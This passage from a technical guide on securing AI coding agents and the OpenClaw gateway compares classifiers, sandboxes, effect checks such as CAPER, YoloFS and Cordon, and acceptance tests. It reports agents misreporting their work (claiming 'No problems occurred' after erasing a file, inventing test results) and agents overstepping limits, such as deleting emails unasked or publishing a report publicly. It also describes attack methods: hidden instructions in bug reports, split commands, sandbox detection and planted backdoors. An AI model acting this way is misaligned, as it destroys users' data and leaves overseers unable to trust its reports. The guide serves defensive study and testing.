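|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
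| Auto mode, first stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| CARE | 7.6 | 2.4 | 91 |
| CARE's fixed rules with a stricter threshold | 9.7 | 0.3 | 2,308 |

The stricter checks stop one or two more harmful commands but also raise hundreds or thousands of false alarms. If every flagged command led to a prompt, approval fatigue would return, and a tired user might approve the few harmful ones. Auto mode avoids most of these prompts by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. It involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if nobody is available.

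The calculation also assumes that harmful commands arrive at random, but an injected instruction can make the agent retry a blocked command in a different form. If each attempt to send data out had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 16% of the time.

### Why the check belongs inside a sandbox

The sandbox limits the damage from the one or two missed commands. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, Anthropic considers no probabilistic defence sufficient by itself and still advises developers to run Claude Code in isolated environments. Liu and colleagues likewise present CARE as an addition to a sandbox.

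A classifier is useful for actions the sandbox has to permit. Anthropic describes a session in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent was about to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Auto mode blocked both actions. A sandbox would have stopped them only by cutting the agent off from services it may have needed for its work.

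Checks based on the user's wishes are weak when the user supplies the harmful instruction, as in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should refuse even if the user asks for them, including sending secrets to outside services. This addresses the right weakness, but the classifier can still fail to recognize such an action, so the network limit remains necessary.

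The five-person company can let its bot's ordinary commands run in the sandbox without prompts. The administrator also wants to restart the document server by chat, which requires a command on the host. She writes a script that only restarts the server and ignores any arguments, and stores it where the agent cannot change it. She puts the script on the allowlist and sets `ask` to `always`. She restarts the server perhaps twice a month, so she has time to read each prompt, and an unexpected one will stand out. She also sets the fallback to `deny`. If an injected email leads the agent to request a restart when no approval screen is open, OpenClaw refuses it.

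## Checking effects without relying on the agent's account

The company's restart script always does the same thing, so whoever approves it knows what will change. The effects of most commands are harder to predict, and people usually rely on the agent's reply to learn what a command did. An effect check uses evidence from the system instead.

### How reliable an agent's report is

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of the time the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% of the time it recognized the harm and apologized, and 11% of the time it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent reported "No problems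 occurred" right after erasing a file.

People post about failures and not about uneventful sessions, so these percentages don't measure how often agents misreport in general. They still show that a reassuring reply is poor evidence when something has gone wrong. Late discovery can also be harmful, since in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data.

An agent can also give a wrong report because its tools gave it too little information. Suppose it asks a booking service for a meeting room. The service books the room, but its response gets lost, and the agent receives only a timeout. The agent may book a second room if it tries again, and if it gives up, it reports a failure although the booking exists. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that better reasoning cannot solve this, because the agent receives the same timeout whether or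 not the booking went through.

Wang kept the task, the injected fault and the model fixed, and changed only the interface through which the agent used its tools. One version let the agent verify the postcondition, the state that should hold after the action. Across three families of models, verification reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points. The benefit depended strongly on the model, whereas features for resuming interrupted work helped all three families. Wang suggests that some interface features partly substitute for what a model might do by itself, so a model that already checks its work may gain little. Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the result does not measure how common false claims are in ordinary use.

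In this experiment, the agent still drew the conclusion from the evidence. An agent that follows an injected instruction could ignore or misstate that evidence. An operator preparing for manipulated agents therefore needs a check whose result doesn't depend on the agent.

### What makes a check independent

An independent check meets three conditions:

- **The agent cannot write the evidence.** A file listing from the agent's own shell does not qualify, because an earlier command may have changed what the listing program shows. The checker should use a separate session, for instance a program on the host that reads the folder directly.
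- **Someone fixes the condition before the action.** Otherwise, a plausible explanation afterwards can make an unexpected change seem acceptable.
- **The checker can stop or reverse the action.** Otherwise, it can only report the damage.

Let Δ be the set of changes that the checker observes, *Q* the changes that the task requires and *P* the changes that the operator permits. The checker accepts the result if:

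*Q* ⊆ Δ ⊆ *P*

The left half catches an agent that claims to have finished work it did not do, and the right half catches one that did more than it should have.

Many developers rely on Git to show them what changed, but Git does not meet the first condition. As Zhong and colleagues note, it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite. It also omits files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. Git can also be poor at reversing changes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) let an agent take a harmful step, undid it and tested whether the work could continue. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue in any of 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12.

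A command's exit code, the number it returns to report success or failure, isn't independent either. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that blocks known destructive commands and copies the workspace before other commands that might change files. If the command returns a failure code, the sandbox restores the copy. This worked in all 20 trials. But a script that deletes the wrong folder and then finishes normally returns a success code, so the sandbox keeps the deletion.

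### Running a command before deciding

Several research systems postpone the decision until after the command has run:

1. Save the current state, or start an overlay, a layer that stores new versions of changed files and leaves the originals untouched.
2. Run the command in a sandbox.
3. Record which files it changed and which connections it attempted.
4. Compare these effects with the task.
5. Keep the changes (commit) or discard them.

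The designs differ mainly in who makes the comparison.

#### A second model decides

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, a checker for coding agents. Each task runs in its own Docker container without network access. CAPER saves the container's state, runs the command once and holds back the output. While the command runs, a tracing program records its system calls.

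The median trace is 62.5 KB, and most of it is irrelevant. CAPER reduces each trace to an effects report with a median length of 0.9 KB. The report lists changed files, with the altered text if a file is small, and any reads of files that usually hold credentials. For each attempted connection, it gives the destination and the files the same process had already read.

A second language model, the approver, receives this report along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the container as it is and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, CAPER starts a new container from the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

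Wu and colleagues tested whether observed effects help by building 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the request and command cannot tell the twins apart.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
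|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The approver given predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than CAPER did, but it also blocked most of the harmless tools. Surprisingly, the approver did best without the conversation (last row). The hidden tools destroyed files in ways that no request could justify, so the conversation probably only gave the approver reasons to excuse them. An approver needs the conversation when the same deletion could be right for one user and wrong for another.

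With CARE, the command checker from the previous section, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, hardly better than with no check. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER, the figure fell to 6.9%. They ran both versions with models from other companies, so this comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

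They also tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark that includes injected instructions, mistakes by the agent and dangerous requests from the user. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, 14.8% with the best existing system and 19.7% with no approval step.

These results depend on a capable approver. In the test with twins, a weaker approver blocked far fewer safe tools when given observed effects (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. CAPER's developers ran the test themselves, with only one run per task.

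#### The agent decides first, then the user

Zhong and colleagues developed YoloFS, a Linux file system that covers the whole disk. When the agent's commands read files they have changed, they get the changed versions, but the original files stay unchanged until the user commits the session. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit.

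Nobody can undo reading a secret, so YoloFS handles reads differently. If a build tries to open the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses the build and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. The user is then deciding about the key itself rather than a harmless-looking build command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks in which an ordinary command also destroyed or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes. In one of these, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but treated this as normal for a deployment. The original files were still intact in all 11 tasks, so the user could have rejected the changes.

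CAPER tested YoloFS with a different model on its own set of 102 dangerous tasks. The agent reversed changes in 66 of them, but 36 (35.3%) still ended in harm. The harm rate apparently leaves out the user's final review, so it mainly measures the agent's judgment.

The final review helps only if the user can read the list. YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per routine task, which should limit approval fatigue. But in one of Zhong and colleagues' performance tests, a session ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to inspect.

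#### Written rules decide about a whole task

CAPER and YoloFS report the effects of each command. Cordon, built by Chen and colleagues, postpones the decision until it can assess the whole task. It intercepts the agent's tool calls, applies file changes to a shadow copy, and puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each action used.

In one example, an agent reads a log that contains an access key, summarizes the log and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Each step is ordinary, and the message may not contain the key itself. Cordon's record still connects the message to the key, so its rules can hold the message back. If the task passes all the rules, Cordon commits the files and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

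Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that all caused harm when run without protection. Their adaptations of existing defences prevented the harm in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The developers had built the workflows around five kinds of harm, such as writing to sensitive files and deleting many files at once, so the result shows that Cordon works against harms that someone has anticipated. Cordon did not reduce success on samples from two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks.

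To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out some folders that change often, including `.git`. Programs on the host may run commands from settings in that folder, so an operator should test whether a change there appears in Cordon's list.

#### Keeping the old versions instead

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes an inverse overlay, which changes the real files immediately and stores the old versions. Other programs can use the results at once, and the user can undo a single command much later, as long as disk space lasts. Undoing a command may conflict with later ones, for example if it installed a package that a later package needs.

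NaSh is a design proposal that has not been tested or had its overhead measured. Its approach suits mistakes that people discover late, but is less suitable for a gateway that reads strangers' messages, because a program on the host could run a planted file before anyone undoes the change.

### What the checks cost

| Design | Who decides | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAPER | A second model | Typically 3.2 seconds for the approver, plus about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command or 1.5 for a blocked one |
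| YoloFS | The agent, then the user | File reads and writes within 2% of normal speed; 3.5 seconds to commit over 100,000 files |
| Cordon | Written rules, with human approval for some actions | Between 7.5% less and 22.7% more time per task, including waits for approval |
| Yan's sandbox | The exit code | 1.82 seconds to copy 250 MB |
| NaSh | The user | None published |

Cordon saved time in one setting because it ended risky tasks early. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but his timings of 4.69 and 6.51 seconds imply about 39%. Copying the workspace also takes longer as it grows. At the same speed, copying 10 GB would take over a minute before each command.

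Saving only the changes avoids this. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) found that one step of a coding agent changed on average about 0.005% of the sandbox's file data. Its system takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, which it does while the agent waits for the model, and an average of 1.86 milliseconds to return to it. The paper gives 1 to 10 seconds for restoring a saved Docker container and 120 to 700 milliseconds for a small virtual machine. The system was built to let agents try many solutions quickly, so these results are evidence about speed, not security.

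With CAPER, most of the delay comes from the approver, so the snapshot need not be the slowest part. A job with 50 commands would take about three minutes longer, which hardly matters for a nightly report but would annoy someone waiting in a chat.

Rolling back files may not be enough, because a background program started by a harmful command could keep running and repeat the damage. DeltaBox restores running processes together with the files, and CAPER replaces the whole container. The command's output can also cause harm if it contains injected text. With YoloFS, the agent reads the output before deciding whether to roll back, so the injected text remains in its context. CAPER withholds the output until the approver allows the command.

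### Cleaning up temporary files: an example

The five-person company's bot saves its results in one writable folder. Its scripts also leave temporary files there, named `temp-` followed by a number. A colleague asks the bot on Slack to clean up the temporary files.

The folder is a bind mount, so deleting a file in the sandbox would delete the real file. The administrator therefore gives the sandbox a copy of the folder. A small host program that the agent cannot change compares the copy with the original and determines whether to apply the changes.

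Before the agent starts, this program lists the files that match the naming rule and finds 40. The task requires deleting these 40 files and permits nothing else, so *P* and *Q* are the same set. The sandbox has no network, so there are no connections to check.

The agent then deletes every file whose name begins with `temp`. The command finishes normally, and the agent replies that it has removed the temporary files. The program on the host observes these changes:

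| Observed change | Number | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files named `temp-` and a number | 40 | Yes |
| Deleted `template-offer.docx` | 1 | No |
| New or altered files | 0 | None expected |

Δ contains one change outside *P*, so the program discards the copy and tells the agent that it deleted a file not on the list. The agent tries again with a narrower pattern, and this time Δ contains exactly the 40 deletions. The program confirms that nobody has edited those files in the meantime, a precaution similar to one Cordon takes before it commits, and then applies the deletions to the real folder.

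Yan's sandbox would have accepted the first attempt, because the command succeeded. A limit on the number of deletions, like one of Cordon's rules, would hardly distinguish 41 deletions from 40. A second model would probably have noticed the missing template, but an exact list catches this mistake every time.

To write such a list, someone has to decide what the request means. Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of deleting all log files in a folder, where it is unclear whether to include subfolders and hidden files, or even what counts as a log file. With the list, the administrator answers these questions before the deletion.

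Nobody can write an exact list of expected changes for a request such as "fix the error in this script". The administrator can still set a limit, such as allowing changes only to that script, and have a developer or a second model review the new text.

### Effects that nobody can roll back

A snapshot can restore files, but as Yan notes, it cannot unsend a web request. A snapshot of the container also would not cover messages that the agent sends through the gateway.

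The safest solution is to delay the action until the check is complete. Cordon's outbox does this, and an employee does it manually for the company's mail assistant by reviewing and sending its drafts. But delay works only if the agent can continue without a reply. An agent that orders a part and then needs the order number has to wait for the real response. For tests of commands that use the network, Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and answers with a placeholder. The approver can then see what the command tried to send, but the command may behave differently than it would with a real response.

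Some actions can be offset by another action. If an agent starts a cloud server by mistake, the checker can have the provider shut it down. Gyawali and colleagues propose that online services offer an undo function for each action, with a stated deadline. They acknowledge that a cloud provider might cancel the action but keep the payment, and that some actions cannot be undone.

The operator should also prevent accidental repeats, like the one in the meeting room example. Many services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. In Wang's experiment, interfaces with this kind of protection reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Similarly, after a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

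### Changes that pass the check

A permitted change can still be harmful. In one of the three YoloFS tasks that the agent misjudged, an installation script replaced the project's settings and secrets file with defaults. The agent examined the new contents and considered them normal for an installation. In the company's folder, a corrected document with a false figure would pass any check based only on which file changed.

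Harm may also come after the single run that CAPER observes, because a program can behave differently the next time or recognize that it is in a sandbox. An attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues list these weaknesses, and neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to the check. The permitted set should therefore exclude files that programs on the host will later run or take instructions from, even if a change to them looks small.

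An agent can steal data without changing any files. In the attack on Claude Cowork described earlier, the agent uploaded private files to an approved Anthropic address with the attacker's valid key. A log that recorded only the address and the result would show a normal, successful request. To detect the theft, the checker needs a log that also identifies the key's account, and has to compare that account with the user's.

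CAPER and Cordon try to trace outgoing data to its source. CAPER records which files a process read before it attempted a connection. This record does not show the source if one command prints a file and the model copies the text into a second command, although the approver may still notice the copying in the conversation. Cordon follows information from one tool call to the next, but only through tools it can observe.

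### Who can observe the sandbox

Many companies install software on employees' computers that records running programs, file changes and network connections. This software provides a useful independent record of what an agent's commands do, because the agent does not write that record.

Such software cannot observe activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, but the operator can still monitor the points where the virtual machine connects to the outside. A program on the host can record every change to a shared folder, and a proxy outside the virtual machine can record every connection. These records cover the files that reach the host and the data that leaves over the network, but not what happened inside the virtual machine.

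CAPER's tracing program appears to run in the same container as the command it observes, so it may be exposed to that command, much like Cowork's proxy inside the virtual machine. Wu and colleagues assume that the container boundary holds, but even then, a command that gained root rights inside the container might interfere with the trace. Comparing files from the host would avoid this problem.

### Attacker text in the evidence

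Evidence that the agent did not write can still contain text from an attacker. OpenClaw's gateway wrote its own logs, for example, yet outsiders could insert text into them until the February 2026 fix described earlier. An effects report has the same weakness, because a command can determine file names, file contents and the addresses it tries to contact. CAPER's approver is directed to treat all of this as evidence and never as instructions. As earlier sections showed, a directive like this makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. Wu and colleagues leave attacks through the report's text to future work.

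Ordinary code that compares names does not have this problem. The company's program would reject the deletion of any file that isn't on the list of 40, even if the file's name contained an instruction to approve the deletion. The administrator can therefore use code to check every condition she can state exactly and send only the remaining changes to a model or a person.

CAPER limits its report to 8 KiB, summarizes whatever doesn't fit and includes the amount omitted. The operator should treat a report that omits file changes as a failed check, because a command could otherwise hide one harmful change among thousands of harmless ones.

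## Combining the layers and testing the result

An exact list of permitted deletions protects a shared folder but does nothing about a stolen access token. Each layer stops only some kinds of harm, so it helps to compare them on specific cases before relying on a combination.

### Six scenarios

The comparison uses the five-person company's setup. Staff commands run in a container without network access, and a program on the host checks file changes before applying them to the shared folder. The agent that reads strangers' messages has no shell, and the keys stay outside the sandbox. A record outside the sandbox lists where messages and connections go, and another machine holds a copy of the approved configuration.

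Each cell shows how one layer would perform without the other two. "Prevents" means the harm does not happen, "limits" means less is lost, "detects" means someone finds out afterwards, and "misses" means the layer makes no difference.

| Scenario | Sandbox | Capability restriction | Effect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for a directory listing | Limits | Prevents | Misses |
| A poisoned email tries to send out a key | Limits | Prevents | Detects |
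| The agent deletes the wrong files by mistake | Limits | Misses | Prevents |
| The agent writes a hook that the host will run | Misses | Misses | Prevents |
| A web page takes over the control plane | Misses | Limits | Detects |
| The operator pastes a harmful prompt | Limits | Limits | Detects |

**Directory listing.** In the sandbox, the stranger gets the names of files in the workspace but not those in anyone's home directory. The workspace file names may still identify customers. The effect check misses the leak because no file changes and the answer goes to the chat where the question was asked. Someone could review every reply before it is sent, but few teams would accept the delay.

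**Poisoned email.** The gateway's stored keys are outside the sandbox, and the container has no network. But a key can still be stolen if an employee once pasted it into a shared document, because a sandboxed command can read the document and the agent can send the key with the messaging tool. Capability restriction prevents the theft only because the company split the work, so that the agent reading the email has no key, no shell and no way to send anything. The effect check detects the unknown destination only after the key has been sent. It would prevent the theft if outgoing messages waited for the check.

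Capability restriction does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong files when its task requires permission to delete files. It can prevent some other deletions. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that was supposed to organize and archive old emails, judged many of them to be expired and deleted them without asking. A sandbox would not have prevented this because the mailbox is on a mail server, but restricting the agent to a mail tool that cannot delete would have. Vague requests make such mistakes more likely. The paper cites an audit of Clawdbot in which 58.9% of all runs were safe, but none of the runs with ambiguous requests were.

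**Hook.** The agent keeps a shell because the staff want it to write scripts, but it can use the same shell to write a hook. If the agent only answered questions, capability restriction would prevent the harm, because the company could remove the shell and the file-writing tools. The effect check works only if it covers hidden files. Using a model that resists single-turn injection is not enough here. In another test that Zheng and colleagues cite, attacks that planted a lasting backdoor in the agent's workspace succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that were highly resistant to single-turn injection.

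**Control plane.** Whoever controls the gateway, which runs outside the sandbox, can switch the sandbox off and restore any tool the operator removed. They cannot give the bot's accounts more rights, because the outside services set those. A read-only database key, for example, remains read-only. The effect check detects the changed configuration by comparing it with the copy on the other machine.

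**Pasted prompt.** Either the sandbox or the capability restriction would have stopped the upload in Anthropic's exercise. But they can only limit the harm from a pasted prompt, since the person who pasted it may also be able to lift the restrictions, for example by approving a command on the host. The effect check detects the upload if someone fixed the permitted destinations beforehand. If the check instead derives what is permitted from the operator's request, it will classify the upload as permitted.

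None of the three layers prevents the harm in the last two rows, because in both the attacker acts with the operator's authority, which also controls the layers. The company needs other measures for these cases, such as installing updates promptly, opening the control page only in a browser that visits no other sites, and requiring a second person to approve configuration changes.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

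Suppose a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured for overeager actions in auto mode, and an effect check misses 10%, an assumed figure. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of harmful actions. If the classifier also misses everything that the effect check misses, the figure is 10%. In general:

P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(effect check misses, given that the classifier missed)

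Testing the effect check alone gives its overall miss rate, which may be much lower than its miss rate on actions that got past the classifier.

Let *a* and *b* be the two miss rates, and let *c* be the share of harmful actions for which a shared cause disables both checks. If the misses are otherwise independent, the share that both miss is:

*c* + (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

| Harmful actions affected by a shared cause | Both checks miss |
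|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10% |

A shared cause that affects one harmful action in 50 nearly doubles the combined miss rate. Improving either check can't bring that rate below *c*, the fraction of harmful actions the shared cause affects, so beyond a certain point it is better to remove the shared cause.

A single fault can weaken several of a gateway's layers at once. The sandbox mode, tool lists and approval settings are all in the same configuration, so a stolen administrator token or one bad edit can weaken all of them. Layers that share a model can also fail together. If the agent misreads a request as permission to delete a folder, a checker that runs on the same model may well make the same mistake.

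Layers that look separate can depend on each other. Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it restricts both file and network access. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Attackers also choose which actions to try, and one who finds an action that both checks miss can repeat it against every similar gateway. The average result over a set of test cases is then a poor measure of the risk.

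The company can reduce the overlap by making the checks rely on different things. A firewall on another machine keeps blocking connections after someone changes the gateway's settings. A check that compares file names in ordinary code does not depend on the agent's interpretation of them.

### How much an added layer helped in tests

Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with each of six models, first without and then with an approval layer they built. Each scenario lasted up to three turns. The layer intercepts tool calls and applies an allowlist, a judgement of the command's intent, risk patterns and a sandbox rule. In the strict setting they used, a person must approve any action of medium risk or above.

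The last column in the table follows from their percentages.

| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer | Missed attacks that the layer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

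The layer caught half of the attacks that Claude missed but under 3% of those that DeepSeek missed, so its misses were not independent of the model's. Someone who had tested the layer only with Claude would expect it to halve DeepSeek's miss rate, from 83% to about 41%, but the rate fell only to 81%.

The layer's design partly explains this. Commands on its allowlist skip the later checks unless they involve a sensitive path, and the layer judges each tool call separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. With and without the layer, DeepSeek carried out all three disguised commands, and Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed instructions hidden in a file to upload environment variables. Chance may also have affected the results, since GPT 5.3 Codex behaved differently in the two runs of the upload scenario.

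The results with the layer are probably optimistic, because Shan and colleagues left tests with real operators to future work. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If all eight extra blocks for GPT 5.3 Codex depended on people who rejected commands at that rate, about one would remain.

The most quoted result is an average defence rate of 17% against sandbox escapes. It comes from three scenarios in which the agent was to read files outside its assigned folder. There was no container, and the test setup logged such attempts without blocking them. The figure therefore measures how often the models' own caution and the pattern checks stopped the attempt, not how well Docker isolates commands. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly present it as the average over all 47 scenarios, which was about 45% without the added layer.

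### Two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 against proprietary agent products.

One product analysed bug reports on GitHub whenever a developer tagged them, and could propose repairs. It had a person in the loop, command lists, a container and monitoring, and the testers got past all of them:

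- **The person:** the testers hid instructions in a bug report. GitHub's formatted page did not display them, but the assistant read the raw text. The development team had treated the tag as consent to anything the agent then did.
- **The command lists:** a command that matched the allowlist skipped the denylist. Some permitted commands could also start other programs.
- **The container:** it allowed outgoing connections, through which the testers gained remote control. From there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories.
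- **The monitoring:** it raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Some of the four layers depended on another layer working. The denylist did not check anything the allowlist had approved, and the monitoring was reliable only if no attacker controlled the internal service.

The other product let customers build their own agents. Its model classified some code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran customers' tools directly, so safeguards that depended on the model had no effect there. Data persisted from one container to the next, which could expose one user's files to another.

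Internal security reviews had not removed these weaknesses, though two products are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that neither user approval nor pattern matching is a reliable control for such agents.

### How overlapping allowlists lead to mistakes

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. They found many layered defences, mostly allowlists, with rules for the gateway, each agent, each session and each tool. The order of precedence is complex. An operator may write a rule that does something unintended, or weaken a protection to get a tool working. An audit can miss the error because the configuration is valid and only the operator knows what it was meant to do.

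OpenClaw's documentation contains an example of how this could happen. If the company connects an outside tool server, its tools appear in ordinary sessions but not in sandboxed ones, which have an additional allowlist. The documentation lists several fixes, and the first is to turn ordinary sandboxing off. That makes the tool appear, but it also sends the agent's shell commands to the host. Adding the tool to the sandbox's allowlist would have been enough. The gateway's log records which rule removed a tool, so the administrator can change only that rule.

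### An acceptance test

The company should test the whole setup before anyone relies on it. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends first recording the host and user account, every channel, the agents that remote senders can reach, and each agent's tools, sandbox mode and credentials. The administrator also records the OpenClaw version and the sets *R*, *W* and *N* from the sandbox's guarantee, so that she can compare the test results with the expected ones.

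She then replaces any old containers. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox CLI*, in a copy from late November 2026, OpenClaw removes a container after 24 idle hours by default, but a regularly used one can keep outdated settings indefinitely. `openclaw sandbox list` shows whether each container matches the current configuration, and `openclaw sandbox recreate --all` removes them all so that OpenClaw builds new ones. She has to stop the gateway before running the second command. With the SSH backend or OpenShell's `remote` mode, that command also deletes the remote workspace, so she must copy out anything she wants to keep beforehand.

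#### Printing the policy and running the audit

`openclaw sandbox explain` prints the policy that results from the overlapping rules. It shows whether a session is sandboxed, which folders are mounted, whether elevated execution is available, which tools the sandbox allows, and whether the tool rule comes from the agent, the gateway or a default. The administrator runs it for each agent and each kind of session, since a private chat and a group may get different results.

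`openclaw security audit` checks the configuration and file permissions against a list of known problems. It reports, for example, container settings that have no effect because sandboxing is off, or a shell that remains available after the operator removes the file-writing tools. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* explains that the `--deep` option adds checks of the running gateway and its plugins. The `--fix` option tightens file permissions and closes open group access, but does not remove tools or replace keys.

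Some audit findings need judgement. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* notes that the warning about unrestricted host commands describes a chosen default and does not prove a fault. The warning would still be a reason for the company to recheck that setting, because it wants its commands to run in a container. The most urgent findings involve open access combined with powerful tools.

An operator can suppress an audit finding they accept. The audit then leaves it out of the main list but always shows that suppressions exist. The administrator should read the suppressions after every audit, because an agent with a shell on the host may be able to add one.

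#### Trying what should fail

The printed policy lists the settings, but the administrator has to attempt a forbidden action to see whether the system enforces them. For this test, she creates marker files that contain only a random phrase. She should not use a real key, because the agent may send whatever it reads to the model provider. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, points out this risk in its advice on OpenClaw.

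| Attempt | Expected result | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a marker file in her home directory | The command fails | The phrase is absent from the transcript |
| Create a file in the read-only workspace | The command fails | The folder on the host |
| Connect to a test server that she runs | No connection | The server's own log |
| Message a test account on another channel | No message | The test account |
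| Save a marker file in a hidden folder among the results | The host program leaves it behind | The shared folder |
| Delete a marker file that is not on the permitted list | The host program rejects the changes | The original folder |
| Write to the bot from an unapproved account | The agent does not start | The gateway's log |

Each attempt at a forbidden action needs a permitted counterpart, such as reading a marker file in the workspace. If the test server is down, a forbidden connection will fail even if the sandbox doesn't block it. A permitted connection from the host would also fail, revealing the outage.

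The model may also refuse an attempt, which leaves the sandbox untested, so the transcript has to show that the command ran and that the system blocked it. The administrator should send the requests through the company's real chat channel. OpenClaw has a command for single runs, `openclaw agent exec`, but its documents disagree about whether it runs in the sandbox. OpenClaw describes the command as keeping a configured sandbox unless the operator chooses an isolated run, while OpenClaw's *Policy* describes a run with the sandbox off and full access to the host.

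Suppose the administrator doesn't recreate the old containers. `explain` reports a read-only workspace and the audit finds nothing wrong, but the test file still appears in the workspace on the host. The container was created while she was trying out `rw`, and it still has write access. Once she recreates it, the test write fails, as it should.

She repeats the test after every update, even if nobody has edited the configuration, because an update can change a default. For example, the setting for where commands run now defaults to `auto`, and the audit checks for operators who still assume it means the sandbox.

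### What a pass shows

A pass shows that this version of OpenClaw, with this configuration, blocked these attempts in the sessions the administrator tested. One blocked attempt is strong evidence that a fixed limit works. For example, if a connection fails because the container has no network, later connections will fail for the same reason.

Results that depend on the model are much weaker. If an agent resists 20 injected emails, its true failure rate could still be almost 14% (at 95% confidence), even if future attacks resemble those tested.

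The test does not cover routes that nobody tried, and it would not reveal an unknown flaw in the kernel or the control page. A clean audit covers even less, because it does not check whether the rules match what the company wants. The optional `openclaw policy` command helps by reporting where the configuration departs from requirements the administrator has written down, such as "Telegram must not be enabled". The command does not block tool calls, and according to OpenClaw, a clean result on data handling does not prove that logs, transcripts and memory files are free of secrets.

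### When a check fails

If a test fails on a gateway that nobody uses yet, the administrator corrects the setting and tests again. If the gateway is in daily use, someone may already have exploited the gap, so the administrator also has to review all activity on it since the last passing test. This is a good reason to keep dated results.

The operator stops the gateway through the service manager, because the operating system may restart a process that is only killed. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also recommends restricting the gateway to local connections, disabling risky direct messages and removing any entry that admits everyone. These changes should be in place before the gateway runs again.

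It is safer to preserve the evidence earlier than OpenClaw's guide suggests. The guide puts this step last, after replacing credentials and reviewing the logs, but some evidence is easily lost. By default, the logs are in `/tmp`, which many systems empty when they restart. The container's temporary files disappear when it stops, and `sandbox recreate` removes the container. solomonneas.dev's *Agent Incident Runbook*, a practitioner's checklist, warns against restoring data before saving the broken state. The administrator copies the container's files, the logs and the whole `~/.openclaw` folder to another machine, and notes the time and the OpenClaw version. The copies contain credentials, so few people should have access.

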